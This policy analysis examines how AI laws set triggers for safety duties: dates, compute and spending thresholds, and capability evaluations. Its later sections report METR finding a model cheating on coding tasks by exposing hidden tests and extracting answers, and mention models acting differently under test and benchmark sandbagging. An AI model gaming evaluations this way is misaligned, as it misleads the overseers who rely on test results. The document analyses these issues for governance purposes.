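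A statutory deadline helps people who sue over delay. Some courts routinely order an agency to act when it has missed one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay*. If Congress has set no deadline, judges weigh several factors and usually defer to the agency. Congress can also write a "hammer" provision, a default rule that takes effect if the agency is late. Wu would rather give rules issued on time a lighter review in court, though she accepts that this may never be appropriate when an agency and Congress strongly disagree.

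Such pressure can lower the quality of the agency's work. Porat, in *Deadlines and Comprehensive Regulations*, summarises research by Carpenter and Grimmer on the Food and Drug Administration, whose reviewers worked faster under deadlines and were more likely to approve drugs they should have rejected. An AI office in a hurry could similarly license auditors who can't tell a sound safety framework from a poor one.

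### The forecast inside a date

A legislature that chooses 2028 has said something about 2027, whether it meant to or not. Take a duty that it could have started a year earlier. Let *c* be the cost of a needless year of the duty, *L* the harm from a year in which the danger exists and the duty does not, and *p* the probability that the danger exists during 2027. Starting a year earlier is worth it if

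*pL* > (1 − *p*)*c*, which is the same as *p* > *c*/(*c* + *L*).

With the illustrative costs used earlier, 1 for a needless year and 10 for a late one, the threshold is a probability of 1/11. A legislature that picks 2028 for such a duty is acting as if the chance of the danger existing in 2027 were below about 9%. If a needless year costs 5 instead of 1, the threshold rises to 1/3.

The AI Futures Project's median forecast for AI that can replace a company's programmers is mid-2028. Anyone who shares that forecast and thinks such a system would be dangerous would find 9% far too low. The Forecasting Research Institute's figures imply roughly a one-in-five chance of AGI by 2039, which makes a 2028 start look early. Illinois's date also assumes that the danger in 2028 will still come from companies that an auditor can visit.

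This reasoning fails if an earlier start was never possible. If competent auditors can't be ready before 2028, the date reflects how long it takes to train them and isn't evidence of any belief about AI. Most of the dates in these laws seem to be set for administrative reasons like this.

| Start date | Duty | Basis for the date |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | AI Act, banned uses | Risks the drafters already considered unacceptable |
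| 2 August 2025 | AI Act, new general-purpose models | The speed of AI progress and adoption |
| 2 August 2026 | AI Act, fines for developers of those models | Administrative: the Act's general start date |
| 2 August 2027 | AI Act, general-purpose models already on sale | Administrative: time to adapt |
| 1 January 2026 | California, SB 53 | Administrative: the usual start for new state laws |
| 1 January 2027 | New York, RAISE Act | Apparently administrative |
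| 2028 | Illinois, SB 315 audits | Probably administrative: time for auditors to set up |
| 1 January 2027 | Colorado, replacement law | Political compromise and time to write rules |

The date for new general-purpose models comes closest to a forecast. The drafters made those duties apply a year before the general start date, and the recital cites the "rapid pace of technological advancements" as the reason. They were judging how fast the technology was moving, not predicting that a particular ability would appear in 2025.

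Elections can also influence dates. *A Race for the Regs*, which studied federal laws from 1995 to 2014, found that Congress was more likely to set rulemaking deadlines when one party controlled both Congress and the presidency. It attributes this to majorities wanting to lock in their policies before they lose power.

If the danger arrives before the deadline, a date chosen for administrative reasons leaves the public just as exposed as one based on a mistaken forecast. But the reason for the date affects what a legislature can do. If Illinois would start audits tomorrow with enough auditors, paying to train more could bring the date forward. If it would still wait, it is relying on a forecast of when the danger will arrive, and legislators should be able to state that forecast.

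## Training compute and spending as triggers

A legislature can tie a duty to an amount of training compute instead of guessing what year it should start. The duty starts for each developer when it trains a model with that much compute. The European Union chose 10^25 FLOP, while California, New York and the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act chose 10^26. Other drafters set the threshold in dollars, based on either the cost of the compute or a developer's total spending on AI.

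### From a training plan to a legal duty

For the usual design of language model, a developer budgets six operations for each parameter (one of the learned numbers in the model) and each token (a word or piece of a word in the training data). A model with 200 billion parameters that learns from 10 trillion tokens therefore takes

6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP,

which is just over the EU threshold and about an eighth of the American one.

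One can also estimate training compute from the hardware. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100, an AI chip, performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. At that rate, a developer would need about 4,100 chips to complete 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, and about 41,000 to complete 10^26. Real chips run below full speed, so the developer would need more chips than this. A cloud company that rents out the chips can check a developer's compute figure without seeing the model or its data.

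The duties that a compute threshold triggers vary by law. The developer of a model above the EU threshold must notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from attack, unless the Commission exempts the model. In the U.S. House, the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026) would make a company a "frontier developer" once it has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 FLOP. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, every such company would have to report critical safety incidents and publish an account of each new model's capabilities and risks by the time the model is released. Heavier duties would depend on the company's size.

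| Law or bill | Threshold | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | In force |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act | 10^26, then revenue and spending tiers | Proposed |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Over $100 million in computing cost | Proposed |
| California, SB 1047 | 10^26 and over $100 million in computing cost | Vetoed in 2024 |

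The two FLOP figures differ by a factor of ten because their drafters meant to cover different models. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, since revoked, used 10^26 when no developer was known to have trained a model with that much computation, so its reporting duties were meant for the next generation of models. The EU figure of 10^25 covered the leading models of the day, such as GPT-4. The executive order also set a threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, because those models need far less computation.

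### Compute as a first filter

More compute tends to lower a model's loss (its error in predicting data), and a lower loss tends to bring more capability. Heim and Koessler accept that both of these links, and the one from capability to risk, are loose. They still defend using compute because it is cheap to measure, hard to fake and available early. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, adds that people often learn what a model can do only after training or even release, and by then somebody may have stolen it.

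Under Heim and Koessler's version of the first filter, a developer that crosses the threshold would notify the regulator and test its model. It might also have to tighten security during training, but could relax it if the tests turned out well. The EU's Digital Services Act already uses a similar threshold for websites. Once a platform has 45 million monthly users in the EU, its owner must assess the risks it poses.

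The computer scientist Sara Hooker, the best-known critic, argues in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is too unstable to support a fixed threshold. Her evidence includes small models that easily outperform large ones. Aya 23 8B beats BLOOM 176B with 4.5% as many parameters, and Llama-3 8B beats Falcon 180B.

These comparisons are weaker evidence than they seem. Parameter count only partly determines training compute, since a small model can be trained on far more data. The better-performing models are also newer, so the comparisons mostly show that methods improve from year to year. They don't show that compute makes no difference among models of the same year, and Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* points out that the leading language models have consistently been those trained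 with the most compute.

Hooker's objection to the choice of number is stronger. None of the policies she examined explains why the threshold is 10^25 or 10^26, and researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale. Heim and Koessler reply that she overlooks the thresholds' purpose as filters, which don't have to mark the point where danger begins. Their reply holds if the threshold is low enough, but 10^26 is low enough only if models below it are safe to ignore.

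*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) offers a more practical defence. Until governments can evaluate models well themselves, compute and cost may be the only measures they can use. If the duty is to register a model, covering too many companies creates some extra paperwork. This agrees with the earlier comparison, in which false triggers did little harm when the duty was light, but it doesn't address missed triggers.

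### What the count leaves out

Heim and Koessler wrote just before OpenAI released o1 in late 2024, as did Hooker. OpenAI trained o1 with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. The model's answers also improve when it uses more computation on a question. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point to a smaller version, o1-mini, which outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics. O1-mini almost certainly used too little training compute to fall under SB 1047.

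Reinforcement learning raises the question of which computation counts. Heim and Koessler wanted regulators to count only pre-training, partly because later stages usually added about 1%. By mid-2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan report, industry observers put the later stages at 10% to 20% of the total and expected the share to grow. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10^25 FLOP in pre-training, and later stages make up 20% of the total. The total is then

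(9 × 10^25) ÷ 0.8 ≈ 1.1 × 10^26.

The model is below the American threshold if only pre-training counts, but above it under the FRONTIER Act, which also counts fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, chosen set of data) and reinforcement learning. The developer might also cross the threshold months after pre-training ends if it decides to do more reinforcement learning. Including the later stages makes the count more complete but reduces the early warning that makes compute attractive as a trigger.

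The recitals of the AI Act go further and include the computation used to generate synthetic data, which is training material written by another model. Ball and Ramakrishnan list other questions that a law would have to settle. Does a developer count the computation twice if a run fails and restarts from an earlier point? If a model keeps learning after release, does all its use count as training? If a covered model discovers a more efficient design, is the next model, built with that design, also covered even though it used less compute? Each question has several defensible answers, and two states could easily choose different ones.

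When a developer modifies an existing model, the FRONTIER Act counts the compute used to train the original model as well as the compute used to modify it. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in pre-training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Read literally, the bill could therefore classify a start-up as a frontier developer for slightly adjusting a very large model that someone else published. SB 1047 avoided this by setting a separate threshold for fine-tuning, at 3 × 10^25 FLOP and $10 million.

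*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines the AI Act and the 2023 executive order, and estimates how much training compute a developer could save with four techniques.

| Technique | Estimated effect | Proposed repair |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Performance rises by about 2% once fine-tuning reaches 14.4% of the original training compute | Count it when it exceeds 15% |
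| Reusing another model, for example by distillation | Saves up to about 10 times | Allow for the saving in the count |
| Expanding a small trained model into a larger one | Saves 20% to 76% | Allow for the saving in the count |
| Using more computation per answer | 100 to 1,000 times more saves about 100 times in training | Count this computation too |

Distillation means training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". If this reduces the compute needed by a full factor of ten, a student trained on 10^25 FLOP could match a model that would otherwise take 10^26. The teacher has to exist first, so its developer may already have legal duties, but these don't pass to whoever trains the student.

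Heavier use of inference could reduce training compute even further. For mathematics and coding, Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that a developer could use 1,000 to 10,000 times less compute in training by using 100,000 to a million times more per answer. That makes every answer very expensive, which would stop an amateur but perhaps not a government. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) also notes that the gains level off, so someone who gave a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times more inference might not be able to make good use of most of it.

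*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* objects that if inference counted, the threshold would depend on how people use a model as well as on the model itself. One customer could run the same model below the threshold and another above it, and the developer couldn't know before training whether the duty would apply.

Pistillo and Villalobos warn that their figures come from experiments designed for other purposes, so a legislature shouldn't copy a tenfold adjustment into a statute. Not every saving is an evasion, because developers already want to save compute to reduce costs, though Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* argues that a legal threshold gives them another reason. Heim and Koessler answer that a developer who uses the same methods with less compute gets a weaker model. The techniques in the table are worrying because they partly avoid that loss of capability.

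### How fast a threshold goes out of date

Even without deliberate avoidance, better methods reduce the compute needed for a given ability. If the requirement falls by a factor of *r* each year, the time it takes to fall tenfold is

*t* = 1 / log10(*r*) years.

If the training compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 each year, a tenfold drop takes about 2.1 years. At a factor of 6, it takes about 1.3 years. If an ability needed 10^26 FLOP when Governor Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, a developer could reach it with 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the statutory threshold, by late 2027 at the slower rate. At the faster rate, it could do so in January 2027, when New York's law takes effect.

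Estimates of *r* vary because they depend on what the researcher measures. Heim and Koessler found only a few studies, and no agreement on which performance test to use or at what stage to apply it. Counting only improvements in pre-training gives a lower rate than also including fine-tuning and better prompting. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that these later enhancements can improve performance as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. The true value of *r* could therefore lie outside the range of 3 to 6.

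A threshold in dollars goes out of date faster than one in compute, because chips also get cheaper. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that renting enough chips for 10^26 operations cost about $70 million, and that the computation a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. On those figures, the AI Kill Switch Act's $100 million would have bought about 1.4 × 10^26 operations in mid-2024 and twice as many by late summer 2026.

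| Yearly fall in the compute an ability needs | Time for 10^26 FLOP to become 10^25 | Time for $100 million to become $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.3 years | 2.3 years |
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 1.6 years |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 1.1 years |

An early draft of SB 1047 would have lowered its compute threshold automatically as training methods improved. The May 2024 version also covered any model trained with enough compute that it could reasonably be expected to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations. The legislature later dropped this wording. Applying it would have required someone to choose benchmarks and determine how a typical 2024 model scored on them, and developers would have lost the simple number that makes a compute threshold easy to apply.

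If officials adjust the threshold by hand, they have to choose whether to lower or raise it. Lowering it keeps it at the same level of ability but brings in universities and small companies as training gets cheaper. Raising it spares them but lets more capable models go unexamined. Heim and Koessler expect that officials may have reason to do either, since society may also get better at coping with a given ability. The FRONTIER Act lets officials raise the threshold but not lower it.

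### How many models are above the line

The compute used in the largest training runs grows about fourfold a year, according to Heim and Koessler, so a fixed threshold can cover more and more large models that have become ordinary. It can also miss small models that have become dangerous.

By July 2024, one developer had officially reported a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and outside estimates put a handful of others above that level. At the end of that year, Pistillo and Villalobos counted about 20 such models and knew of none above 10^26. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training runs, had calculated slightly too early a date for crossing 10^26, projecting that the top models would pass it during 2024 if compute kept growing fourfold a year.

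If past trends continue, there will be between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a central estimate of 165. For 10^26 FLOP, the range is 45 to 148, with a central estimate of 81. At a constant growth rate, the number of models above 10^25 would rise from 20 in late 2024 to about 57 at the end of 2026 on its way to 165. Nobody can check such a figure exactly, because many developers don't publish their training compute. To find models that may exceed 10^25, Epoch AI looks for ones whose test scores match those of models known to be above it.

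An office that can examine 20 models a year may be unable to examine 165. In another analysis, Epoch AI concludes that regulators will have to cope with large numbers of models or raise their thresholds over time. Hooker proposes a threshold that adjusts each year to cover a fixed percentage of new models, ranked on compute and several other measures. A rule that covered every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run would also keep the workload steady, at around 14 to 16 models. But, like any definition relative to the frontier, it would stop covering some models that were still as dangerous as before.

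The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have federal experts define "frontier model" by the capabilities that cause concern. That would deal with drift, but it would replace a number that developers can calculate with one that somebody has to find by testing.

### Triggers on the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies rather than use a property of their models as the trigger. Their sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. American law already regulates banks and insurers at the company level, because their products change quickly and a failure in the company can suddenly make a safe product dangerous. Drug regulators approve products individually, which suits an industry where development is slow and a pill doesn't change after it is made.

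The argument for spending triggers is strongest where the danger doesn't come mainly from any single model. A company might fail to protect a secret training method, hire a saboteur, or run hundreds of small models together as one system. A rule about models over 10^26 FLOP could miss all of these. Company budgets also change more slowly than training techniques, and legislators understand budgets better. But a spending rule would not cover a small firm that distils a dangerous model for a few million dollars, and people can dispute what counts as AI research, just as they dispute what counts as training.

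The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives combines the two approaches. It defines a "large" frontier developer as one that, together with its affiliates, had over $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the previous 36 months. A "very large" one had over $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit. Very large ones would also have to retain a licensed organisation to judge continuously whether their safeguards are adequate.

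These tiers apply only to companies that have already trained a model above 10^26 FLOP. A firm that spent $20 billion on smaller models would fall outside them, so the bill keeps the weakness that Ball and Ramakrishnan wanted to remove. Under the revenue test, a research company that is funded by investors and sells nothing is never "large", however much it spends. The definition of spending also includes security and evaluation, so a company near the limit could cross it by hiring more safety staff.

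The tiers count spending over the previous 36 months, so they take effect later than Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample clause, which counts planned spending. A company that already meets the compute and revenue tests and starts spending $250 million a month would reach $1 billion after four months. It would then have 90 days to publish its framework, so the duty would take effect about seven months after the spending began. The sample clause would cover the company from the start.

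### A trigger that follows investment

Developers cross compute thresholds and spending tiers when they can afford to, whether or not their models are dangerous. When forecasts of AGI are wrong, this limitation matters more than any loophole. By Belfield's figures, OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4. At fourfold growth a year, a developer starting from there would reach 10^26 in 14 months. That calculation requires no assumption about what the resulting model will be able to do. Belfield thought a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP possible by 2030, given hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. If investors provide the money and dangerous capabilities still take until 2050, developers will have crossed every threshold in the table of laws decades too early.

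Bengio and colleagues hoped that triggers would keep strict rules from taking effect if progress was slow. A compute threshold does this only if investment is slow too.

| What happens | 10^26 FLOP threshold | FRONTIER Act spending tiers |
|---|---|---|
| Danger comes soon, from larger training runs | Duty starts in time | Duty starts in time |
| Danger comes soon, from a cheap method at a small firm | Missed | Missed |
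| Danger is decades away and investment continues | Duty starts decades early | Duty starts decades early |
| Danger is decades away and investment collapses | Developers already covered stay covered | Developers drop out as their three-year totals fall |

Only the spending tiers relax after a collapse, because they are based on a moving total. The bill's 10^26 test depends on whether a company "has trained" such a model, and that remains true however little the company does afterwards.

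In the earlier worked example, a dangerous capability arrives in 2028, 2032 or 2042, with equal probability. Suppose developers cross the compute threshold in 2025 in all three cases. The duty is then needless for 3, 7 or 17 years, an average of 9. If each needless year adds 1 to the loss, the average loss is 9, compared with 6 for a fixed date of 2028. If each needless year adds 5, the average loss is 45, compared with 30 for the best fixed date. A capability trigger that always worked would have led to a loss of 5.

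For registration or incident reporting, that difference is small, and a compute threshold is a reasonable way to decide who should have the duty because it spares nearly every small company. But if the duty is to halt a training run or withstand a hostile state's hackers, the threshold gives almost no protection against a forecast that was decades too early. A legislature that wants such protection has to measure what the models can do.

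## Capability evaluations as triggers

Someone has to describe a dangerous ability precisely enough for testers to look for it before a law can tie a duty to it. Holden Karnofsky calls such an ability a tripwire. His *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024) proposes six. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, two concern cyberattacks, and the others are mass persuasion and the automation of AI research. Karnofsky discloses that he is married to the president of Anthropic and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI, which would have to obey any such rules.

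### One tripwire, from threat to safeguard

The basic weapons tripwire concerns a threat from existing kinds of weapons. Karnofsky thinks that someone with the right training could make and release certain chemical or biological agents on a modest budget, without especially scarce materials. Few people have that training, and very few of them would want to use it this way. A model that advised as well as an expert would give the training to anyone. Based on estimates of what Covid-19 cost, the damage could reach trillions of dollars. Suppliers of synthetic DNA could reduce the threat by screening their orders better.

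The threat determines the relevant capability. The model must advise a college-educated novice as effectively as a human expert would, giving the novice a substantial chance of success. Karnofsky's illustrative figures of six months, $50,000 and a 10% chance make this specific enough to test. Company policies in 2024 were vaguer. OpenAI's referred to "meaningfully improved assistance" and Google's to "significantly enabling a non-expert". Two honest testers could disagree about whether a model had reached either level.

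The ideal test would mean making real weapons, so Karnofsky proposes a "limit eval", the hardest test anyone could run in practice. Novices would attempt the most difficult steps in a laboratory with a harmless substitute, such as a pathogen that poses similar technical problems but doesn't spread between people. Some would have the model's help and others only search engines and textbooks. The Carnegie Endowment primer suggests running a similar study with a human expert answering the novices' messages in place of a model, to test whether expert-level help would create the threat. If novices fail even with an expert's help, a model as good as the expert is less worrying than it seemed.

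The question sets that developers mostly use are cheaper, and a model that does badly on them is far from the triggering capability. But a model that does well may still be unable to guide a beginner through months of laboratory work, so these tests stop being informative when models become capable enough to be a concern.

The passing score is hard to set because a small trial can be inconclusive. Suppose the threshold is a 10% chance of success and 30 novices try the task with the model's help. If none succeeds, the testers can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 10%. To be as confident that it is above 10%, they need at least seven successes. One to six successes would leave the question open, so the law has to specify what happens in that case.

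| True success rate with the model | Duty starts only on proof that the rate is above 10% | Duty starts unless testers can rule out 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Almost never | In 26% of studies |
| 5% | Almost never | In 79% |
| 20% | In 39% | Almost always |
| 40% | In 98% | Almost always |

Under the first rule, a model that gives novices twice the permitted chance of success does not trigger the duty in about 60% of studies. Under the second, a model that gives them half the permitted chance triggers it in about 80%. A larger study would reduce both errors, but each extra novice needs months of supervised laboratory time.

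The 10% figure also needs justification. Koessler and colleagues would start from the amount of risk society accepts and work backwards to the capability that exceeds it. But the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) warns that numerical estimates of some AI risks have unacceptably large error bars. For now, 10% is a judgment about how much help to a would-be terrorist is too much.

Once a model crosses the tripwire, its developer must keep users from getting the dangerous advice and terrorist groups from stealing the weights. Karnofsky thought in 2024 that both might need technical breakthroughs. He deliberately chose tripwires that call for difficult safeguards, because a developer can adopt an easy safeguard as soon as the risk seems plausible.

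### Who sets the level in current law

Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 names a test and a score at which duties begin. The AI Act comes closest with "high-impact capabilities", but this standard compares a model with the most advanced models instead of measuring a particular danger, so a model could meet it without being much use to a terrorist. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use training compute to determine which models they cover.

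SB 53 gives capability thresholds legal force in California but lets each large developer set its own. The developer must publish a framework explaining how it decides whether a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and must follow that framework. According to an analysis written for the California State Assembly before SB 53 passed, the bill prescribes no particular standards for these plans. A developer may later change its thresholds, but if it makes a material change to its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

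The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, is more demanding. Signatories define "systemic risk tiers" based on measurable capabilities, though the Code doesn't specify the capability levels. They include at least one tier that their model hasn't reached, describe the safeguards that each tier would require, and estimate when they will reach the next one.

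METR (2025) published a sample framework that marks which passages derive from the Code and which from SB 53. The sample covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It describes an unacceptable tier as one where the risk would be unacceptable without adequate safeguards. This description is circular until a developer adds specific tests and scores.

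The quality of laws with capability-keyed triggers depends on safety frameworks that the regulated companies write. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses these frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries like nuclear power, aviation and finance, partly because legislation now refers to the frameworks. A regulator could use similar criteria to reject a weak framework, but only if the law gave it that power.

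### A draft law with four levels of concern

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, made an early attempt to write capability levels into a statute. Its *Model Legislation* (2024) offered Congress a complete bill, with a new federal agency, permits and emergency powers. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz went through it section by section in *RTFB*.

| Level of concern | How a system reaches it | What follows |
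|---|---|---|
| Low | Under 10^24 FLOP in the final training run | Nothing |
| Medium | At least 10^24 FLOP | The developer registers its training plan and tests the system every month |
| High | A capability that could pose a major security risk, or capabilities at or near the frontier | Separate permits for hardware, training, holding the weights and deployment |
| Extremely high | The agency defines this within 12 months | The agency sets deployment requirements within 30 months |

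The draft used compute as a first filter and a test score as the trigger. If a medium-concern system reached 80% on any of several listed benchmarks, the draft required its developer to report the result and stop training, because the system now counted as high-concern. Unlike anything in SB 53, this threshold was a public number that applied to every company.

The trigger was also crude. Because any single benchmark was enough, the easiest on the list would in practice have set the threshold. The agency had to review the thresholds for high concern each year, but thezvi complained that it only had to consider whether they were adequate, not whether they were still necessary. Companies usually want high scores for their advertising, but under this bill a high score would have halted a training run, so they would have been tempted to score just below the threshold, at 79%. The draft made deliberately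 sabotaging a benchmark score a misdemeanour, and thezvi thought it should be a felony.

Nobody had defined the top level, and thezvi pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic had left similar gaps in their own frameworks. If the agency had met both deadlines exactly, it would have known which systems were of extreme concern 18 months before it decided what their developers had to do to deploy them. The Center for AI Policy (2025) later rewrote the bill to exempt developers who spend less than $1 billion on training, and to require independent auditors to certify a system's safeguards before its developer could get a deployment permit.

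### One model, three measurements

A statute could require extra security for any model with a 50% time horizon above 40 hours. In June 2026, METR tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's new flagship, on METR's software tasks (METR, 2026). It detected more cheating than from any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed a task's secret tests. In another, it extracted source code that gave the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

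| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval | Above 40 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Far outside the reliable range | Yes |

Two of the three methods give a result that would trigger the duty, though METR didn't consider any of the figures a robust measurement. The outcome also depends on the standard of proof. If the law required the whole interval to lie above 40 hours, neither of the first two results would trigger the duty. If it instead exempted a model only when the whole interval lay below 40 hours, the second result would trigger the duty and the first would fall exactly on the threshold.

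The right method depends on the danger the legislature has in mind. A model that cheats by taking the answer hasn't shown that it can do a week of programming without cheating. But counting the cheating as a failure could understate the model's ability, since it might have managed the task without cheating. And if the legislature is worried about models that evade human control, the cheating is itself a warning. METR adds that prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats, so an evaluator who rephrased the instructions might change the model's legal status.

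METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared. Experts can reasonably handle a failed measurement this way, but a statute whose only trigger was a 40-hour threshold would not allow it.

A 40-hour threshold is also beyond what the test can measure. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes a suite of more than 100 coding tasks, the longest of which take a person a day. METR considers results above 16 hours unreliable. When it discarded the attempts in which the model cheated, it had no data left for several of its most informative long tasks.

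Other test suites have the same problem. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved almost all of the tasks it was given to do without writing out its reasoning. No one had yet built a test hard enough to measure this ability, so the paper could give only a rough range for the model's time horizon, from 8 minutes to an hour. The same researchers' median forecast, using data up to April 2026, had been that such horizons could pass 7 minutes by 2028, so the ability arrived earlier than forecast.

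Harder tests help, but they can change what the trigger measures. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR has added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. A model could therefore exceed a 40-hour time horizon on tasks that a computer can mark while remaining poor at work that takes judgment. Naam argues that this is already normal inside AI companies. If the duty is meant for models that can run a research programme, the trigger would then be a false positive.

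Sometimes the benchmark itself is flawed. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems on which developers had long competed. The audit examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 82 of them (59.4%), or about 16% of the benchmark, had tests that rejected correct solutions. A model that solved every problem correctly, but not in the way those tests required, could score as little as 84% and so fail to trigger a law with a threshold of 85%. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which can raise a score without any gain in ability. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected another well-known benchmark, FrontierMath, after finding errors in 42% of its problems.

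Models may also behave differently when they detect that they are in a test.

### Company thresholds under pressure

AI companies have been trying out capability thresholds since 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds them in the policies of twelve companies, along with conditions for halting deployment. Some companies have now reached their own thresholds, and their responses are the best available evidence of how such a trigger works when complying costs a company money.

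OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a "High" level and, above it, a "Critical" one. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in that family, including the cheapest, as High for cyberattacks and for biological and chemical risk. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the unreleased GPT-6 Astra was Critical for cyberattacks, and it paused internal work on it that didn't meet stricter controls. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* states that the company classified Astra as Critical on 1 September, making it the company's first model at that level. Two days later, OpenAI began releasing a version that refuses advanced hacking requests, while giving a small group of testers access to the model's full abilities.

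OpenAI acted on its doubts more than three weeks before it had a firm finding, as a safety margin is meant to allow. But the consequences of a Critical finding had become milder. When the Carnegie Endowment primer described OpenAI's framework in 2024, a model that was still Critical after safeguards could not be developed further. OpenAI has since revised the framework. In 2026 the Critical finding led to restricted access, and OpenAI itself decided the restrictions were enough.

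Anthropic faced the same uncertainty about biological weapons. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under its stricter ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the relevant threshold, though it had not established that it had. In June 2026 Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Mythos 5 that, without safeguards, the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that it had not crossed the next threshold, which concerns novel chemical or biological weapons. These statements can both be true because helping an expert team with known weapons differs from helping it invent new ones. But an outsider would need to see the tests to know how close the model came to the next threshold.

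It is disputed whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold for automated AI research. In thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR says that, from her reading of METR's November report and Anthropic's policy, the company appears to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold. METR estimates that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed, which would put the company almost exactly at the threshold if "dramatic" means a doubling. According to Infobae, METR also warns that the benchmark index behind the estimate may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check.

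In February 2026, in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it reached a capability threshold without adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead, and that stopping wouldn't help anyone. The company also argued that the thresholds were less distinct than it had hoped, because tests could neither establish the danger nor rule it out.

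Chris Painter, METR's policy director, had seen a draft and found the change understandable, but he thought it showed that methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with the models. He also worried that without a clear tripwire, the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that set off an alarm. Painter's concern is the more serious one for a legislature. A fuzzy threshold justifies improving the tests or acting earlier, but it doesn't justify removing the consequence.

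Kaplan's point about competitors is stronger, but it supports legislation. A law that binds every company removes much of the disadvantage of stopping first, at least among the companies it covers. SB 53 doesn't do this, because it holds Anthropic only to whatever framework Anthropic has published. The company could have made the same change under that law by publishing the new version and its reasons.

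### Reducing the errors

One remedy is to use several tests for each threshold. Suppose three tests each miss 20% of dangerous models and wrongly flag 20% of harmless ones. If one positive result triggers the duty, it will miss fewer than 1% of dangerous models but apply to about 49% of harmless ones. Requiring all three results to be positive reverses these two error rates. Requiring two out of three cuts both to about 10%.

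That calculation assumes the tests fail independently, but they often won't, because a team that prompts a model badly in one test will probably do so in the others. Requiring several tests also makes a law harder to follow. Cravath (2026), an American law firm, argues that a qualitative test with many parts would create too much uncertainty and discourage innovation. A two-out-of-three rule with published scores largely avoids that problem, though its scores go out of date just as a single score does.

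The "cannot rule out" standard handles uncertainty by putting the burden of proof on the developer. Karnofsky reaches a similar position because testing has limits. A model that does well on the hardest test anyone can run may still lack the dangerous ability, but nobody has a practical way to find out, so he would assume a strong possibility that the model has it. In the table of 30 novices, this standard almost never misses a dangerous model. It suits duties light enough that a false trigger does little harm.

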